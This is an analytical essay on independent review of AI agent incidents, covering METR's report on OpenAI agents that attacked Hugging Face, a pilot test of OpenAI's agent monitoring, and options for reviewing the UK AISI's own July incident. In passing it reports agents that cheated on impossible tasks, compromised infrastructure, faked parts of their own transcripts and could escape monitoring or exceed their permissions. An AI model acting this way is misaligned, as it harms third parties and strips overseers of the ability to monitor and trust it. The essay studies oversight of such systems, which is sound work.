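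METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 into the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of the agents' computing budgets and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The budgets matter little to most readers, but the training context may help explain why the agents behaved as they did. METR marked that removal in the text.

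A company can influence a report in ways that a redaction statement doesn't cover. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR acknowledged in a footnote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. This unusually candid admission gives readers a reason to pay more attention to METR's numbers than to its praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

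### Did OpenAI narrow the review too far?

The main criticism is that OpenAI dictated the terms and kept METR away from the most important events. The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, who argued that the agents' massive compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important than the Hugging Face attack for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. His view carries some weight because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three reviewers. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the idea that trade secrets justify such limits. She said outside reviewers get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

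OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. It called the collaboration "an important precedent for the industry" and said it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. METR had already addressed some of the criticism in its report, where it described what was out of scope, argued that bringing researchers in early was very valuable, and pointed out that OpenAI's own understanding was still changing at the time.

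The critics seem right about the scope. Over three visits OpenAI gave METR far more evidence, but METR's seven questions and the cut-off date stayed the same. METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI had a reasonable explanation for choosing 13 July as the cut-off, since it was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. That date makes sense for studying the attack, but it is a poor cut-off for judging how well OpenAI controls its agents, which is what most outsiders want to know.

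METR's case for accepting the terms is also reasonable. If it had refused, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account, and METR obtained enough evidence to answer most of its questions. But other companies may wrongly treat a report on seven agreed questions as evidence that there are no problems elsewhere.

### Two other arrangements

METR was working inside OpenAI under a second agreement at the same time. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several ways agents could have escaped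 monitoring or exceeded their permissions.

| | Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI monitoring pilot | Monitoring test at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Three | Two | One |
| Time | Six days over three visits | Three weeks | Three weeks |
| Subject | A past incident | OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems |
| Public account | 91-page report, 26 August 2026 | Broad summary, 22 October 2026 | Post, 26 March 2026 |

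OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got only a broad summary. The difference is partly justified, because a detailed account of how to evade a monitor could help someone evade it. But METR and Redwood had to accept that they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. That restriction is harder to defend, since disclosing only that something important is missing wouldn't help an attacker. The two groups expect greater transparency in future evaluations.

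Follow-up was also weak. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The summary appeared ten weeks after the pilot ended, whereas METR published the Hugging Face report ten days after its last visit. OpenAI could have used some of those ten weeks to let the reviewers try their attacks again.

The pilot covered part of what the Hugging Face investigation had left out. It assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, a period that includes the attack. Its report may therefore help explain why OpenAI failed to notice the agents sooner, but the report is private, so outsiders can't combine it with the investigation's findings.

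METR reported in March that its researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring also worked inside the company. An embedded reviewer can find weaknesses before an incident, while an investigator who arrives afterwards has to reconstruct events from the surviving records. Embedding also gives the reviewer time to learn how the systems work in practice, but it may make them more sympathetic to the people they work alongside. A review of "a subset" of the systems also provides no evidence about the rest.

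METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026. A returning reviewer can check whether the company acted on earlier advice, which the OpenAI investigation did not allow. But several of these reviews covered only one section of a document Anthropic had written, so the company had already framed the subject. Repeated reviews don't guarantee openness either, since Anthropic admitted to heavy redactions in November.

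### METR's proposal for fuller investigations

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. Companies would log incidents systematically and examine the worst in depth, with outsiders leading the investigation or at least reviewing it closely. METR had catalogued its 44 incidents by then, so it did not regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off.

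The Decoder divides the proposed questions into two groups. The first concerns what happened: which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents reasoned, and whether they deceived people or worked together. The second concerns the root cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would deal with it.

Six of the seven questions that OpenAI accepted resemble questions in the proposal, and they cover much of the first group. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI added the seventh question, which asked whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair, and METR found that the impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways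 to cheat, but its answer was also the most likely to shift attention from the model to the test.

METR wants investigators looking for a root cause to be able to run every model involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough investigations would also use ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model's behaviour changes. This access could help settle disputes such as the one between AISI and Anthropic over why newer Claude models attack less often.

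Companies will object that training data is among their most valuable secrets. METR accepts that a full investigation could also take weeks or months, so it proposes starting with a narrower one that quickly gives the public basic facts. The six days at OpenAI make sense as that first stage, provided someone then carries out the full investigation.

METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September. According to METR, it covered the Hugging Face incident, patterns in the risks from agents across the industry, and how to better anticipate future incidents.

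Others want to take the choice away from companies. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside specialists such as METR. US Senator Richard Blumenthal argued for mandatory independent audits in a letter to OpenAI on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026) also feared that changes OpenAI was making to its models would make similar investigations harder.

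A body with legal powers could have demanded the records from after 13 July. METR found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but staff might be more guarded with such a body. It might also take longer to start than METR, which was on site within three weeks of the attack. Voluntary reviewers could establish the first facts, and investigators with legal powers could then pursue whatever the company had placed out of scope.

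### A checklist for any outside review

1. **Who chose the questions?** Look for questions that the reviewers wanted to ask and the organisation refused.
2. **Do the dates run from the first warning to the completed repair?** If not, check what happened just outside them.
3. **Who selected the evidence?** A simple search that the reviewers can repeat is better than a set of records that the organisation picked.
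4. **Did the reviewers measure what was missing?** They can do this by comparing two sets of records, as METR did with messages and transcripts.
5. **Could they rerun the model?** Without this, they depend heavily on what the agents wrote about themselves.
6. **How much did people read themselves?** If AI did most of the reading, find out which model it was and how often anyone checked its work.
7. **Can the reviewers disclose that something important is missing?** This matters more than the number of redactions.
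8. **Did the organisation influence the tone?** Corrections of fact are normal, but readers should know about changes in emphasis.
9. **What would a harsh report cost the reviewers?** Consider future access and free computing as well as fees.
10. **Who tested the repairs?** Until someone outside has tried to defeat them, readers have only the organisation's word that they work.

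## Reviewing a government institute from outside

METR was working inside OpenAI within three weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. Its review of AISI has moved more slowly, at least in public. On 4 August AISI said it intended to work with METR on "an independent third-party review" of the July incident and that the two were still working out the scope. As of 4 December 2026, there was no public sign of the review's terms, progress or result.

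This doesn't show that either side has dropped the review. METR may be working in private, or it may have waited for AISI's own investigation, which came out only on 23 October. AISI stated an intention but gave no date, so nobody can say that the review is late. Either organisation could clear this up with a short statement.

METR may also examine the incident through a review with Anthropic. On 31 August Anthropic described its own three incidents and AISI's, and said it too was planning an independent review with METR. Anthropic got at least as far as gathering records, and its staff found their fourth incident while doing so. It isn't clear whether the review covers the AISI case. If it does, METR could have evidence from both parties to the main disagreement about July, which is how much to blame the model and how much the test. METR would then be well placed to settle the question,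 provided readers could see which party had supplied what.

### What changes when the reviewed body is a government

OpenAI could choose to show METR its own confidential information, but AISI holds a good deal that belongs to others. AISI has acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tooling and details of their safeguards to help with its testing. AISI may therefore need consent from the companies whose models misbehaved before it can show a reviewer everything. METR has its own agreements with both companies, but those presumably cover only what the companies give METR directly.

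National security could restrict a reviewer further, since AISI works closely with the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In this case the obstacle should be fairly small, because AISI published the prompt and a 35-page technical report within a week, which it probably wouldn't have done if much of the material were classified. A test involving biological weapons would be much harder to open to outside review.

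The British government also usually declines to discuss AISI's work. When MPs asked in January which developers had given AISI early access, and in February what it had found out about xAI's model Grok, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary". Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, carries both answers, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Grok* (2026). The government doesn't apply this rule strictly, since AISI named two models in August and Narayan named a third in October. A reviewer could reasonably ask for the names of the other five models in the July test.

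The Freedom of Information Act makes a public body easier to examine than a company in one respect. It covers the Cabinet Office, so anyone can ask for the terms of the METR review. Exemptions for security and commercial confidentiality would probably cover much of the technical evidence, but they seem unlikely to justify withholding a list of questions and dates.

Ministers have a stake in what a review finds, because a report that found AISI careless would be awkward while they are promoting it abroad. Narayan told The Indian Express in August that identifying new behaviour like this was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". In September the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a leading role for AISI in AI safety on a trip to the United Nations, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By the start of December he was offering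 AISI's expertise to other countries, and 10 Downing Street had announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

The same campaign gives ministers a reason to want a review, though. One of the four principles Burnham is promoting is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, so foreign governments and companies may well ask whether anyone has checked AISI. Burnham also had AISI publish its letter briefing him on AI risks, so he could presumably have it publish the terms of a review.

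### What Parliament has asked

Ministers answer to Parliament for AISI's work, a form of outside scrutiny that AI companies don't face. When the institute changed its name in February 2025, Kyle, then technology secretary, promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* to keep both Houses informed about it.

MPs have found AISI hard to reach since then. Byrne (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to complain that the committee's July request for a meeting had gone almost two months without confirmation (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away for their party conferences. The committee wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce, and the letter doesn't mention the July incident. AISI spent much of the period dealing with the aftermath of that incident, which may partly explain the delay, but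 it should still manage to answer a committee if it hopes to be trusted with more influence.

Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) with questions about the Hugging Face attack, including whether the existing requirements for reporting such events were adequate. The committee has not asked about the incident in AISI's own test, which AISI had disclosed a month before the letter.

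AISI's move to the Cabinet Office may have contributed to the trouble by leaving responsibility unclear. Byrne describes his committee's job as scrutinising the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and Narayan holds posts in both departments.

### Whether METR is the right reviewer

METR is strongest at working out what agents did and how they reasoned. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said that policymakers need factual information about what people have observed in AI systems. METR's Hugging Face report supplied such information, and few other organisations have read as many transcripts of agents misbehaving.

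It could also run the comparison of correct and faulty instructions that AISI left out of its own investigation. Anthropic would first have to give it access to Mythos 5 without cyber filters, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other half of the case is why AISI put off its network controls and left an old risk judgement in place, and METR has less experience with that kind of question. Answering it requires reading internal emails and asking managers who approved what. METR's terms at OpenAI did not cover such questions.

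METR's ties to the parties are a more serious concern because they could bias it in different directions. AISI is one of METR's funders and partners, which might make METR reluctant to blame the test. Anthropic and OpenAI control METR's access to models, which might make it reluctant to blame the models. METR has also grown closer to Anthropic since August. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to assess the company's risks. This access could help answer the questions left open in July about how Anthropic trains its models, but it also means that some METR staff work alongside the developer of Mythos 5.

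Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that METR has enough people for that arrangement. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him as arguing that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and reports his view that whatever they don't reach will go unreviewed. AISI's incident is much smaller, at 122 runs, so a few people could review it properly. But METR has only around 35 staff, and the six at Anthropic are presumably among those it would most like to send to AISI.

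METR, like AISI, also evaluates models, and it holds credentials for models without their usual safeguards. If METR criticised AISI's test settings, some of the criticism might apply to its own practice. This needn't make its report lenient, but METR should describe that practice alongside its verdict on AISI's.

### METR's security record

METR would have to protect whatever AISI showed it, and it had two security failures in 2026. One was a theft in March, which began with a researcher who had no access to sensitive material and was running agents on a personal cloud server. An AI system had written much of the software, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its key.

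The bug that METR overlooked in May is more relevant to AISI. It affected a public transcript viewer whose database should have held nothing sensitive, but METR had put some output from sensitive models there by mistake. METR believes the attackers never obtained any of it. METR classifies output from models with their safeguards disabled as sensitive, and AISI's July transcripts contain such output. A similar mistake could have exposed those transcripts, along with the names of the people the agents approached.

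Since the March theft, METR has hired a head of security and moved its public services onto separate systems. Its outside security consultants checked its findings on the theft and have since done more testing. The remaining risk is manageable, because METR could read the records on AISI's premises and machines, much as its researcher did in the pilot at OpenAI. That would slow the analysis, though probably not by much for 122 transcripts.

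### Access that AISI can't demand

AISI depends on the same companies as METR. Its voluntary testing had covered more than 30 models by October 2025, according to an answer from Narayan in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company or a foreign government can easily interrupt this testing, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI was not among them, and that this was the first time it had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. De Zoete acknowledged this in a letter that month. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, names the recipient as Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee. An extract in The Tribune's *Build machines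 that serve us* says that Anthropic had not singled AISI out, because no organisation outside the United States had the model.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

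None of these reports describes the request as a response to AISI's July incident. Its stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* links the request to a series of AI break-ins and mentions the Australian health portal, but not AISI's test.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence that access had returned came on 23 October, when AISI published its investigation of the July agents. It included 300 runs of Mythos 5.1, so AISI had evidently obtained that model by then. Narayan acknowledged that this access might not last; the Indian Express quotes him as saying that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed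 about the permanence of any outcome".

An institute in this position has a reason to be lenient with its suppliers. There is some evidence that AISI has not been, since its October study harshly criticized Mythos 5 and appeared within weeks of the dispute over access. But the study mostly concerned the model's faults, and Anthropic cooperated with it. A reviewer could look for subtler effects by asking to see AISI's correspondence with both companies about the August report and the changes between drafts.

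### Other possible reviewers

AISI chose METR, and no law required it to choose anyone. Several other bodies could do some or all of the work.

| Reviewer | Independence from AISI | Powers | Expertise | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Outside government, but AISI helps fund it | None beyond what AISI agrees to | Strong on agents' behaviour | Depends on the agreed terms |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Weak: same government, and it helped with the repairs | Mainly advisory | Strong on network security | Its own choice, and much of its work is secret |
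| Parliamentary committee | Strong, though MPs from the governing party usually hold most seats | Can call for witnesses and papers, but rarely forces ministers to comply | Little of its own; can appoint advisers | Publishes its reports and most evidence |
| National Audit Office | Strong: it reports to Parliament | Legal right to see departments' records | Strong on management, limited on AI | Publishes its reports |
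| Another country's institute | Varies, and some have agreements with AISI | None in Britain | Strong on testing models | Both governments would have to agree |
| Statutory investigator | Strong if the law protects it | Could compel evidence | Would have to recruit it | The law could require it |

Despite its technical skill, the NCSC is the least suitable of these to review what happened in July, because it would be assessing repairs that it supported. It would be more useful giving evidence to another reviewer.

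A parliamentary committee could start soonest, by questioning de Zoete in public about the backlog and asking when METR will report. But committee hearings are short, and officials normally give evidence on behalf of ministers, so MPs would learn more if they already had a technical report.

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, is well suited to answering the questions METR is least equipped to answer. In 2017 it investigated how the WannaCry cyberattack had affected the NHS, including what officials had known beforehand and whether hospitals had acted on warnings. It could examine AISI's risk judgements in the same way. It is not allowed to question the merits of government policy, so it couldn't rule on whether Britain should test models with their filters off. It would also need help to interpret a transcript.

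Foreign institutes understand the work best because they run similar tests, but most of them also collaborate with AISI. AISI has coordinated their international network since December 2025, as a minister told MPs in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The Australian institute's agreement with AISI allows for staff exchanges, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The American institute belongs to the government that asked companies to hold back their models, which would complicate a review of either institute by the other. Using a small team from two or three institutes would reduce the influence of these ties. Its members would learn lessons for their own tests, and they would know that AISI might one day review their institutes.

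Independence is hard to find in such a small field. In her letter to Narayan, Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. He has since resigned from ARIA. Any organisation reviewing AISI would need to ask its own staff about their past and prospective employers.

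The most promising combination of reviewers for the July incident is METR to examine the agents and the National Audit Office to examine the decisions, because each makes up for the other's main weakness. They could work separately, sharing only a timeline. Their reviews should cover the period from April, when the network controls were added to the backlog, to the October repairs.

### A permanent investigator

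Britain already has a model for investigating accidents without the consent of those involved. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Its inspectors can enter sites, take evidence and require witnesses to answer. They also investigate serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, so a near miss like July's would not be excluded just because a careful maintainer stopped it. The branch publishes its reports, and organisations that receive its recommendations must reply.

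Two features of the model would help with investigating AI incidents. The law restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings, which encourages people to speak openly. An AI investigator could offer similar protection to an engineer who had misconfigured a prompt. Aircraft manufacturers also give investigators technical advice without controlling the findings, and Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same. The branch sits within the Department for Transport but runs its investigations independently, so the government might not have to create a new body.

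The comparison has limits. Aircraft carry recorders designed to survive a crash, whereas some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own transcripts. An investigator could compel AISI to hand over its records but might struggle to get training data from a company in California. Britain may also have too few serious cases to keep a specialist team busy, which is a reason to let the team call on METR or a foreign institute.

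The government's October plan for proper review of serious AI incidents went some way in this direction, but Narayan named no reviewer. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the culture department, the NCSC and AISI are to work out how to respond to and contain incidents involving agents. AISI is a sensible choice because it has been through such an incident, but it would be helping to write procedures that might apply to any future incident of its own.

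The detailed rules should therefore bar any organization from reviewing an incident it took part in, and should specify whether government testers are themselves subject to review. If the new powers apply only to companies, the next incident at AISI will get an outside review only if AISI asks for one.
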